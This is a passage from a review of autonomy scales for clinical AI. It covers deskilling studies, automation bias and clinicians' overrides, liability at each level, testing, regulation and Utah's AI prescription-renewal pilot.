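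A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
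|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The study was prospective and had a larger sample than the Polish one, but some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and doctors estimated polyp size by eye.

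The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help little in a handover, because a standby clinician is in the Polish doctors' position, using the AI routinely and then having to manage without it at short notice. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to handovers, although it is the weaker of the two.

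Neither study tested a handover, because the AI only highlighted possible polyps and the doctor performed the whole examination. A doctor on standby for an AI that sets every dose would get much less practice, so the loss of skill could be greater, but we can't tell from these studies how much greater. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a single before-and-after study and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

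van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, which is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In reply, the Polish team called its own work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

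This seems a sensible precaution even though the size of the effect is uncertain, because software can fail without alerting the clinician. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack that suddenly removes AI support. Ordinary practice with the AI off would not fully prepare a doctor for that, since the doctor would be in charge from the start. The simulation training that Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed could begin halfway through a case, with the AI's last dose still running and no message explaining what went wrong.

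## Can a clinician override the AI, and do clinicians do so when they should?

A clinician overrides an AI when they reject or reverse its decision on their own initiative. Overrides matter most when the AI is wrong but issues no alarm or handover request, because the clinician then has to notice the error unprompted.

### When each ladder allows an override

A clinician can reject an output before it takes effect, interrupt an action under way, or reverse a decision afterwards. The levels in the table follow from the clinician's duties under each ladder.

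| Ladder | Reject before it takes effect | Interrupt while under way | Level at which the power lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman | 1 and 2 | Presumably 3, by the backup clinician | 4 |
| Festor | 1 | 2, at any time; 3 is unclear | 4 |
| Kim | 1 to 3 | 3, for decisions the AI makes itself; 4, for unusual cases | 5, apart from high-level oversight |
| Shujaat | 1 and 2; at checkpoints on 3 and 4 | 3 | 5, apart from review afterwards |

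Bitterman, Aerts and Mak do not discuss overriding directly. At their levels 1 and 2, nothing happens until the clinician decides, so the clinician can override the AI by ignoring its advice. Festor and colleagues explicitly address overriding only at level 2. At level 3, they describe clinicians stepping in when the AI requests help, but not on their own initiative.

At Kim level 4, the clinician handles unusual cases. A wrong dose that looks ordinary is not an unusual case, so the clinician has little reason under this definition to check it.

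Only the Shujaat ladder describes what human oversight remains when nobody can intervene in real time. At level 5, people review the work after the machine has finished. They might order a repair or withdraw the system, but the first patient will already have been treated.

None of the autonomy scales forbids a clinician from stepping in at the top levels, but clinicians lose the ability in practice because systems at those levels are not designed to rely on anyone being there. A hospital could restore it by putting a doctor at the bedside, though this would arguably also lower the system's level.

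The ladders also don't specify how quickly the AI must yield. A medical rule could not just require it to disengage at once, as J3016 does up to level 3, because switching off a vasopressor pump could be more dangerous than the dose the doctor objects to. For a drug like that, an override should probably set the pump to a rate the doctor chooses rather than stop it.

Two shorter schemes treat the power to override differently. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, the clinician keeps the authority to override a "cooperative" agent, but the definition of a "fully autonomous" agent does not mention that authority. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* has a separate dimension of autonomy that covers who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions and who overrides the system.

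### An override needs somebody watching

Suppose a pressure sensor slips and reads too low, so the AI raises a septic patient's vasopressor dose. At Festor level 2, a doctor is watching and can see that the patient looks well. At level 3, the doctor is on another ward. The doctor may have the authority to reverse the increase, but nothing prompts them to check, and the AI assigns high confidence to the reading.

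The earlier handover example shows that an override is of little use when no one is watching the AI's decisions. A doctor would have to check 920 decisions to find the 8 errors that the AI did not flag, or one error in every 115 decisions, and level 3 is supposed to remove this kind of work.

Even a clinician who is present may not override the AI when they should. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* identifies "supervisory neglect" as the main risk at level 3, where the dentist can override the robot and is supposed to monitor it, but fails to intervene when something unusual happens. An autonomy scale that lets clinicians override the AI without requiring them to monitor it therefore offers little protection, and even if it does require monitoring, the protection depends on how well clinicians do it.

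### What physicians do with wrong advice

The clearest evidence comes from trials in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

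Half the physicians saw unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
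|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The physicians caught some of the errors. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the cases with bad advice. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the bad advice.

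The trial had no group without AI, so it measured the harm of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to working alone. It was also small, and a model that errs in half its cases is much worse than a hospital would knowingly buy. Still, the size of the drop is worrying because these physicians had trained for the task and were free to ignore the model.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups, and each physician assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice to both groups contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The first group saw only the advice, while the second also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or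 green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging but limited evidence for human judgement. The ratings were averages of assessments by three other language models, so the physicians were helped partly by a second automated opinion about where the errors were. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown.

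Explanations are a more common remedy, but they may not work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

Citations can make bad advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Every physician answered every question both alone and with CORA, so the comparison was not randomised.

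In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. Trusting the citations was still reasonable. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation, and 65.8% when they did not. But because citations are usually a helpful cue, a wrong answer that seems well supported is more dangerous. The physicians in the study also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage that busy wards often lack.

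### Why the rejection rate is a poor measure

*BehaviorSFT* notes that alert fatigue leads to high override rates. Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians dismiss alerts, but the rate alone cannot show whether the fault lies with the alerts or with the clinicians dismissing them.

The share of warnings that doctors dismiss doesn't show whether they dismiss the right ones. Suppose a program issues 100 drug warnings, 10 of them important, and doctors dismiss 90. Their judgement was perfect if they dismissed only the unimportant warnings, but terrible if the 90 included all 10 important ones.

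The same problem appears in real data on AI advice. The study by Chanda and colleagues included 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Physicians declined CORA's answer in 92 of them (42%), rightly in 31 and wrongly in 61. With perfect judgement, they would have declined it only in the 48 cases (22%) where it was wrong, but declining 48 correct answers would have produced the same rate.

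To find out whether its clinicians override the AI when they should, a hospital therefore has to follow up individual cases. It should check a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations, since the AI errors that clinicians failed to override are only among the accepted ones.

### The dispute over human checking

The prevailing view in medicine is that AI should support physicians, who make the final decision. The American College of Physicians, for example, holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 article in *JAMA*, argues the opposite for the cognitive parts of medicine. These include taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

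The article's central claim is that once AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, because people who try to correct the AI will tend to make its results worse. It predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skill. It describes medicine as "rapidly approaching the transition point", so its case for removing the physician is partly a forecast.

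Khosla Ventures, a venture-capital firm, hosts the article's opening on its website. Such a firm could profit from the spread of autonomous medical AI, while physicians' organisations have an interest in keeping physicians in charge. But whether the argument is right depends on what happens when clinicians correct an AI that is better than they are.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow a direct test. The last two rows of this table are calculated from them.

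| Who chooses the answer | Correct decisions out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect choice between the physician's first answer and CORA's | 692 | 94.0% |

Physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. They answered correctly in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but incorrectly in 67 where it was right. This supports the *JAMA* article's claim, at least for exam-style questions in one specialty.

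The bottom row complicates this picture because the physicians knew something useful in the 48 cases where only they were right, so a better way of combining their answers with the AI's could in principle beat the AI. But they had no reliable way to tell those cases from the 171 in which only the AI was right. An override policy improves on the AI alone only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and the physicians' overrides did not meet that condition.

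That condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose physicians are right in 700 of 1,000 cases and the AI is right in 970, and their errors are unrelated. Only the physician is right in 21 cases, and only the AI is right in 291. Physicians who behaved as they did with CORA would correct about 14 of the AI's errors and replace about 104 of its correct answers with wrong ones. To do no worse than the AI alone, they could reject its advice in at most about 5% of the 291 cases where only the AI was right. Physicians would probably defer more to a system that good, so they would overrule fewer correct answers but also catch fewer errors.

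The randomised trials give the *JAMA* article more limited support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4, now several generations old, improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, the improvement was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly in an exploratory comparison.

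In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested the AI giving either the first opinion or the second. Physicians did better in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone in either. These trials do not show that adding a physician makes the AI's answers more accurate, nor do they show that it makes them less accurate.

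The guardrailed AMIE study comes closer to showing harm, since the reviewers' edits worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them.

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from the Machine and Hybrid Intelligence Lab at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs "AI teammates" that synthesise data and handle paperwork while clinicians supply context, ethical judgement and accountability. It accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but not for complex diagnosis and treatment.

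Much of the commentary's evidence concerns questions other than overrides. It cites a system built from the best available AI agents that reached 67.7% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 77.4% for one built from weaker agents that worked together better. This comparison is a good reason to test whole systems, but it doesn't show that a human would have caught the errors. The commentary also cites clinicians who spent 43% less time on documentation with an AI scribe, which is a finding about workload.

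One of the commentary's examples is evidence against relying on human checking. According to the commentary, a 2024 article in *Nature Communications* showed that high-performing clinicians' accuracy fell by almost half with AI support, because they deferred to the AI even when their own first judgement was right. The commentary treats this as a failure of AI, but it is equally a failure of the clinicians who were supposed to be the safeguard.

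*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) defends oversight on more practical grounds. The study interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly every participant said current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. The head of a health AI start-up said society has no suitable framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong operate unsupervised when the stakes are high.

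The interviews are good evidence of what people in the field believe and what hospitals require, but not of whether the checking works. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and few were front-line clinicians with little exposure to AI. The lead author also had a grant from Accenture, a consulting company. One participant thought that verification was "probably a bigger bottleneck than generation", which suggests that oversight may be hardest to do well where people most want it. Another described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect, but the interviews do not show how many bad settings that review catches.

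The trials with planted errors provide a stronger case for human checking. In the 44-physician trial, the physicians given altered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, although ChatGPT's advice was right in only half of them, assuming the planted errors displaced the correct diagnosis. Checking helped a great deal because the advice was so often wrong. This is consistent with the *JAMA* article, which is about AI that is consistently better than physicians. But a good system can become a bad one after a faulty update or when it is used on patients outside its operating domain, so a physician may be worth keeping as a safeguard, even if this somewhat lowers average accuracy when the system is working normally.

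The studies also leave out what may be the clinician's main advantage, which is access to information the AI lacks. Physicians and AI worked from the same written cases, so physicians could override the AI only by interpreting the same facts differently. At the bedside, a nurse can see that the pressure sensor has slipped. An override based on such information seems much more likely to be right than one based on a different reading of the same record. Hospitals could reasonably make these overrides easy, while asking for a second opinion before overrides that only reinterpret the record. However, a nurse's observations can protect the patient only if the nurse is in the room.

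## Who is responsible at each level, and what testing does it require?

If an AI gives a septic patient too much vasopressor and nobody overrides it, someone is responsible for the harm and may have to pay compensation. J3016 leaves the question of who is responsible to the law. Most of the medical scales address this question, and on three of them responsibility starts to shift away from the clinician at level 3.

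| Level | Bitterman | Festor | Kim | Shujaat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | Human | Clinician | Clinician |
| 1 | Clinician | Human | Clinician | Clinician |
| 2 | Clinician | Human | Clinician, for the whole task | Clinician |
| 3 | Depends on whether the AI or the backup clinician caused the error | "AI" | Not stated | Shared by clinician and system |
| 4 | Developer | "AI" | Not stated | Shared, institutional |
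| 5 | Developer | No such level | Not stated | Institution and regulator |

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak hold the clinician liable for assistive systems because the clinician makes the final judgement. For autonomous systems, they cite the American Medical Association's recommendation that developers be liable. At level 3, they would ask whether the AI caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after stepping in as the backup.

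That rule works when the AI sets a dangerous dose without alerting anyone, or when a doctor takes over with enough time to read the case and orders the wrong drug. It is much harder to apply when the AI alerts the doctor eight minutes late, and the doctor, with two minutes to read the case, picks a dose they would have rejected given more time. The rule also leaves out the hospital, which may have given that doctor four wards to cover.

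Shujaat spreads responsibility more widely from level 3 upwards, across clinicians, developers, institutions and regulators, because a robot may make an error even when the dentist supervises it properly, and traditional malpractice law fits that situation poorly. The ladder doesn't set each party's share, so an injured patient would still not know whom to sue.

### What could it mean for an AI to be responsible?

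The Festor ladder uses one column for both who makes the final decision and who bears the burden of responsibility. At levels 3 and 4, "AI" is a sensible answer for who makes the decision, but it is hard to see how an AI could bear the responsibility.

Verdicchio and Perin argue that an agent can be responsible only if it can deliberate and recognises its decisions as its own. They say blame and punishment influence behaviour because both the offender and society regard the act as the offender's. They think AI lacks this self-awareness, so blaming it would achieve nothing. People can still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but only to prevent further harm. Verdicchio and Perin compare this to the security measures that courts impose on dangerous offenders who aren't responsible for their crimes because of mental illness.

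Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be aware in this way, but who pays doesn't depend on the answer. A dosing program has no money or insurance, so if "AI" in the table meant that no person or company was liable, the patient would bear the cost. Festor and colleagues probably meant only that the clinician is no longer responsible, which leaves open whether responsibility passes to the developer, the hospital or somebody else.

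### Does responsibility slide from the doctor to the designer?

Verdicchio and Perin consider what would follow if the Bitterman levels governed responsibility. As automation increased, doctors could rely on the system more, so responsibility would shift from them towards the designer or programmer. They object that this reduces a large network of people to two parties, the clinician and the developer.

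Their example is software that looks for malformations of the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A missed malformation could have any of these causes:

- The MRI scanner malfunctions.
- The image-processing software removes the abnormality.
- Scaling the image to match a reference atlas of the brain hides it.
- The researchers' geometric model omits the feature that the disease changes.
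- The classifying software malfunctions.
- The software is right, but the clinician overrules it.

A neural network adds at least two more possible sources of error: the people who choose its settings and the people who supply its training data.

Verdicchio and Perin propose a "principle of confidence" instead. In traffic or an operating theatre, each person may assume that the others are doing their jobs unless there are clear signs that someone isn't. Likewise, a doctor could rely on a certified AI without constantly checking it, but would have a duty to contradict it if it showed concrete signs of error. A doctor who used the system on patients outside its certified scope, or trusted it despite serious doubts, could be responsible for the result.

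Verdicchio and Perin's objection to shifting responsibility from the doctor to the developer is right about the developer's side. "The developer" may be several companies, and some of the causes on the list have nothing to do with any of them. But the objection doesn't show that the doctor's share should stay the same as autonomy rises. A doctor on another ward sees fewer signs of error than one at the bedside, so Verdicchio and Perin's own principle of confidence would give the absent doctor fewer occasions to contradict the AI. The principle therefore produces part of the shift they criticise.

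They also recognise a problem with the principle, because a doctor may have to check the AI's conclusion to notice that something is wrong with it. For opaque systems, they suggest that doctors should reach their own diagnosis even when no fault is visible. This would protect patients from some errors but remove most of the time saved.

### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association recommendation that Bitterman and colleagues cited in 2020 is still the association's policy. Delegates reaffirmed the 2019 text in 2025, and it appears in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that reprints the association's current policies. Its general principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It requires developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability, including in their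 contracts with users, for harm that comes directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, and to carry suitable insurance.

Two further rules cover parties that the autonomy scales mostly leave out. An organisation that requires clinicians to use an AI, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear all the resulting liability. Anyone who enforces a secrecy clause about a product's flaws should be liable for any harm. Physicians should not be liable for an AI's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety.

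These are the policies of a physicians' association, so they suit its members, and they don't bind courts. The principle behind them is still good, because a developer can find a fault through testing and fix it in thousands of copies of a program, while a doctor can at best catch it one patient at a time.

The association has since put more emphasis on physician control. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates at the June 2026 annual meeting voted to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous AI to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, with auditable evidence of safety and efficacy. These tools would also be subject to appropriate liability rules. The delegates asked for a study of whether and how to license AI that performs clinical functions.

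The resolution that reprints the policies cites Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. It went beyond those policies by proposing model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to stop state medical boards from licensing AI.

The association's newer demand for physician control is in tension with its older liability policy. If a treating physician directs the AI, a developer can argue that the physician was responsible for the result, so keeping physicians in charge may make it harder to hold developers liable.

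### What recent laws say

No law or ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to make liability for clinical AI depend on a numbered level. The two most relevant legal changes apply to all degrees of autonomy.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" but applies the same rule at every level. The privacy group EPIC gives misdiagnosis as an example of a harm the law could cover. Supporters argued in a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025) that injured Californians would have no recourse if companies could blame their machines.

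Defendants therefore can't escape responsibility under the law just by blaming the AI, but the law doesn't specify which person or organization is responsible. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that others were at fault. In the septic patient's case, the developer could argue that the hospital ignored a faulty pressure sensor, and the hospital could argue that the software should have detected the fault.

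The second change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and Inside Privacy lists AI and other software among the products the directive newly covers. Only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's new act applies to products placed on the market from 9 December. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it removes the previous cap on liability and makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence.

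Pinsent Masons also says that strict liability will cover AI decision-support tools, whereas on the Bitterman ladder only the clinician is liable for an assistive system. If defective software recommends ten times the right dose and a doctor orders it, the manufacturer may still be liable. The patient would have to show that the product was defective, which is harder when the software gave a plausible recommendation that turned out badly. The EU withdrew a planned separate directive on AI liability, which makes the coverage of software in the product rules more important, according to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*.

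An older EU rule does depend on how much a machine decides, but it covers permission, not compensation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines whether patients could use it to refuse automated medical decisions, since the EU's AI Act gives them no such right. Legal scholars have criticised Article 22 as ineffective in practice. It also has only one threshold, so it couldn't distinguish among the lower levels of autonomy.

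### What testing should come before each level?

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak want developers to test every system on outside data that reflect the patients it is meant for. They consider this insufficient even for level 1, because such tests are usually run under ideal conditions, whereas a hospital has different software and equipment, and users of varying skill. They therefore also want every system to go through a closely supervised pilot in the clinic, with clinicians as backup and with data scientists who understand the system's limits.

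A system intended to be autonomous should first pass safety tests as an assistive tool. Later trials should measure safety, efficacy and equity. One suggested measure is diagnosability, the share of patients for whom the system produces a usable result. For example, an eye-screening program might be accurate whenever it gives a result but give none for many patients in a particular group. Developers should keep monitoring performance after release, particularly for autonomous systems.

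*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* ties its tests more closely to the levels:

| Level | Type of test | What it should measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Past data, with experts' judgements as the reference | Accuracy, time taken to decide, whether users trust the AI too much or too little |
| Approaching 3 | Silent running alongside clinicians | Performance in real clinics, including unusual cases |
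| 3 | Prospective clinical study | Safety, how often people interrupt the system, supervisors' workload |
| 4 | Outcome studies and monitoring after release | Complications, long-term effectiveness, reliability |
| 5 | Exploration only in tightly limited settings | Not specified |

The Bitterman scheme is stricter about level 1 systems, because it requires a pilot study in the clinic before they enter ordinary use. The Shujaat scheme is more specific about level 3, and its measures of interruptions and workload would help to show whether the supervision works.

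Starting with assistive use is sensible, but success at that level is weaker evidence for autonomy than it may seem. Clinicians may have corrected the AI's worst errors, so the trial has to record the AI's original advice. An assistive trial also can't test handover from the AI to a clinician, because the clinician is in charge throughout.

Silent running solves the first of these problems, since nobody acts on the AI's output. It suits a stroke detector better than a dosing program because, like old records, it can't show how the patient would have responded to the AI's dose. A dosing program eventually needs testing on patients, with a clinician close by.

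Detecting rare errors also requires large trials. If a trial finds no serious errors in *n* patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The median trial in Rokach's analysis had 193 participants, so even with no serious errors, a trial of that size could not rule out a rate of about 1.6%, or one patient in 64. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a serious error. Large trials matter most at level 4, where no clinician is there to catch errors.

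The Festor and Kim ladders list no tests for each level and set no pass mark, though the Festor ladder's baseline of ordinary care could serve as one. *BehaviorSFT* does recommend that hospitals log every unprompted action by the AI and what clinicians did next, so that they can trace errors to their cause.

The level alone is also a poor guide to how much testing a system needs. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts uses into four tiers by how severe and direct the harm from an error would be, from R0 for administration to R3 for direct or time-critical action. It puts decision support in R2 even if a clinician signs off.

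### Do regulators use the levels?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum do not appear to have adopted a numbered autonomy scale, though their guidance may include one somewhere. Their main classifications start from intended use and risk.

The forum's 2014 framework for medical software has four categories, I to IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs care, drives it, or directly diagnoses or treats. The second factor somewhat resembles autonomy, but the categories don't specify who watches the system or who is the fallback. The original proposal for the EU's AI Act, as Verdicchio and Perin describe it, sorted AI into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk, and gave medical devices as an example of high risk.

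Shujaat suggests that regulation should become stricter at level 3, where software starts to act. In some jurisdictions, advisory software may not count as a medical device if clinicians can independently evaluate its output. That condition doesn't match the levels exactly, and software at a low level can still be regulated as a device. For example, the FDA had approved stroke-detection software that Festor and colleagues put at level 1.

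PHTI's policy proposal, *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), uses four numbered levels for AI prescribing: assistive, semi-autonomous, supervised autonomy and fully autonomous. PHTI is a research institute, so its scale has no regulatory force.

### The billing categories

The American Medical Association's CPT taxonomy of assistive, augmentative and autonomous AI, in force since 1 January 2022, is the closest thing to an official autonomy scale. US public and private insurers use CPT codes to track and pay for medical services. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains how the association's working group designed the taxonomy and gives examples.

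| Category | What the software does | Must a physician interpret and report? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data | Yes | Computer-aided detection on medical images |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data in a clinically useful way | Yes | Estimate, from a CT scan, of how far a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches its own conclusion | No | Eye examination for diabetic retinopathy |

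The categories are meant to show how much work remains for the physician. The codes value that work by the time, skill and mental effort it takes, and by the stress of risk to the patient. AI doesn't always reduce the work, and Frank and colleagues note that complicated output can add to it.

Unlike the ladders, this scale has a body that decides where a service belongs. A developer who wants a new code submits technical details, and the association's editorial panel chooses the category. In February 2022 the panel changed the description of the eye examination from "automated" to "autonomous". The working group thought "automated" suggested a more efficient workflow rather than a machine that interprets the image itself.

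Calling software "autonomous" could also affect who is liable for an error. Software at the lowest autonomous billing level, which still needs a physician to act, would be at level 2 on the Bitterman ladder, where the clinician is liable. The association's liability policy assigns liability for "autonomous" AI to developers. If the word means the same there as in the billing codes, the developer of the same software would be liable for a misdiagnosis.

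## Where do real clinical systems fall on the ladders?

The panel that decides on billing codes grades one service at a time. Researchers have also tried to grade many systems at once, using scales with fewer levels than the ladders.

### Sorting systems in bulk

Lyell, Coiera and colleagues (2021), in *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, searched the medical devices the FDA had approved up to February 2020. They found 59 approvals for machine-learning products meant for clinicians, covering 49 devices, and gave each device one of three levels of autonomy.

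| Level | What the device does | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Supports a decision that the clinician makes, such as a diagnosis | 23 |
| Autonomous information | Produces information for the clinician to use, such as a measurement of how well the heart pumps | 12 |
| Autonomous decision | Makes a decision within the task, such as which scans a radiologist should read first | 14 |

They also recorded which stage of human information processing each device automated. The most common stage was selecting a decision (29 devices), followed by analysing information (14). At least 15 of the devices that selected a decision were therefore below the top level of autonomy. A device can propose an answer and still leave the choice to the clinician.

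These counts are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate medical language models, but they include a disagreement that still matters. Lyell and colleagues put software that moves suspected strokes up the reading list at their highest level, while Festor and colleagues put stroke-detection software at level 1. Both placements are reasonable, because the level depends on which decision the rater considers. The software sets the order in which scans are read, but a physician decides on the treatment.

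Rokach's analysis of 8,532 registered trials is much larger and more recent. Rokach first searched a trial registry for AI-related keywords, then had Claude estimate the probability that each trial involved AI. Rokach included trials at 95% or above and excluded those at 20% or below. A second model, Gemini, assessed the rest, and a person reviewed the cases that remained doubtful. Claude then assigned levels of autonomy based on each trial's design and intervention, and refined them using the detailed description and main outcomes.

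| Level | What the trial's description had to show |
|---|---|
| 1, silent | The AI only observes, and the care team sees no output |
| 2, advisory | A clinician receives the output and keeps authority over what follows |
| 3, embedded | The AI enters orders, starts a care pathway or redirects patients, and the design does not require a clinician's override in each case |
| 4, closed-loop | The AI changes a treatment setting without a human approving each adjustment |

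Rokach gives a total only for level 4, which has 184 trials, or 2.2% of the sample. Besides automated insulin delivery trials, there are about 10 of anaesthesia or sedation, 10 of breathing support or oxygen, 8 of nerve or brain stimulation, 6 of blood pressure control and 1 of antibiotics. Including the insulin trials, these groups add up to about 165, and Rokach does not describe the other 19 or so.

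Rokach points out that closed-loop systems have succeeded where a stable signal, such as glucose or depth of anaesthesia, can guide the next adjustment. This fits the earlier comparison between sedation and sepsis.

Rokach's level 4, however, differs from level 4 on the ladders. It depends on whether anyone approves each adjustment, not on whether anyone is watching. A sedation system under an anaesthetist's constant supervision is at level 4 on Rokach's scale but level 2 on that of Festor and colleagues.

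In automated insulin delivery, the backup is the patient, who wears the device at home and deals with its alarms. None of the ladders provides for this, although the user is normally the backup in a car. The device would be at Festor level 3 if a trained patient counts as the human backup, and at level 4 if only a clinician does.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Registry entries are too short to settle questions like these. A system with public operating rules is a better test of the ladders. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has been handling prescription renewal requests from Utah residents. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

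The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

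A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI interviews the patient about why they take the medicine, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests they should have had.
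4. The AI applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

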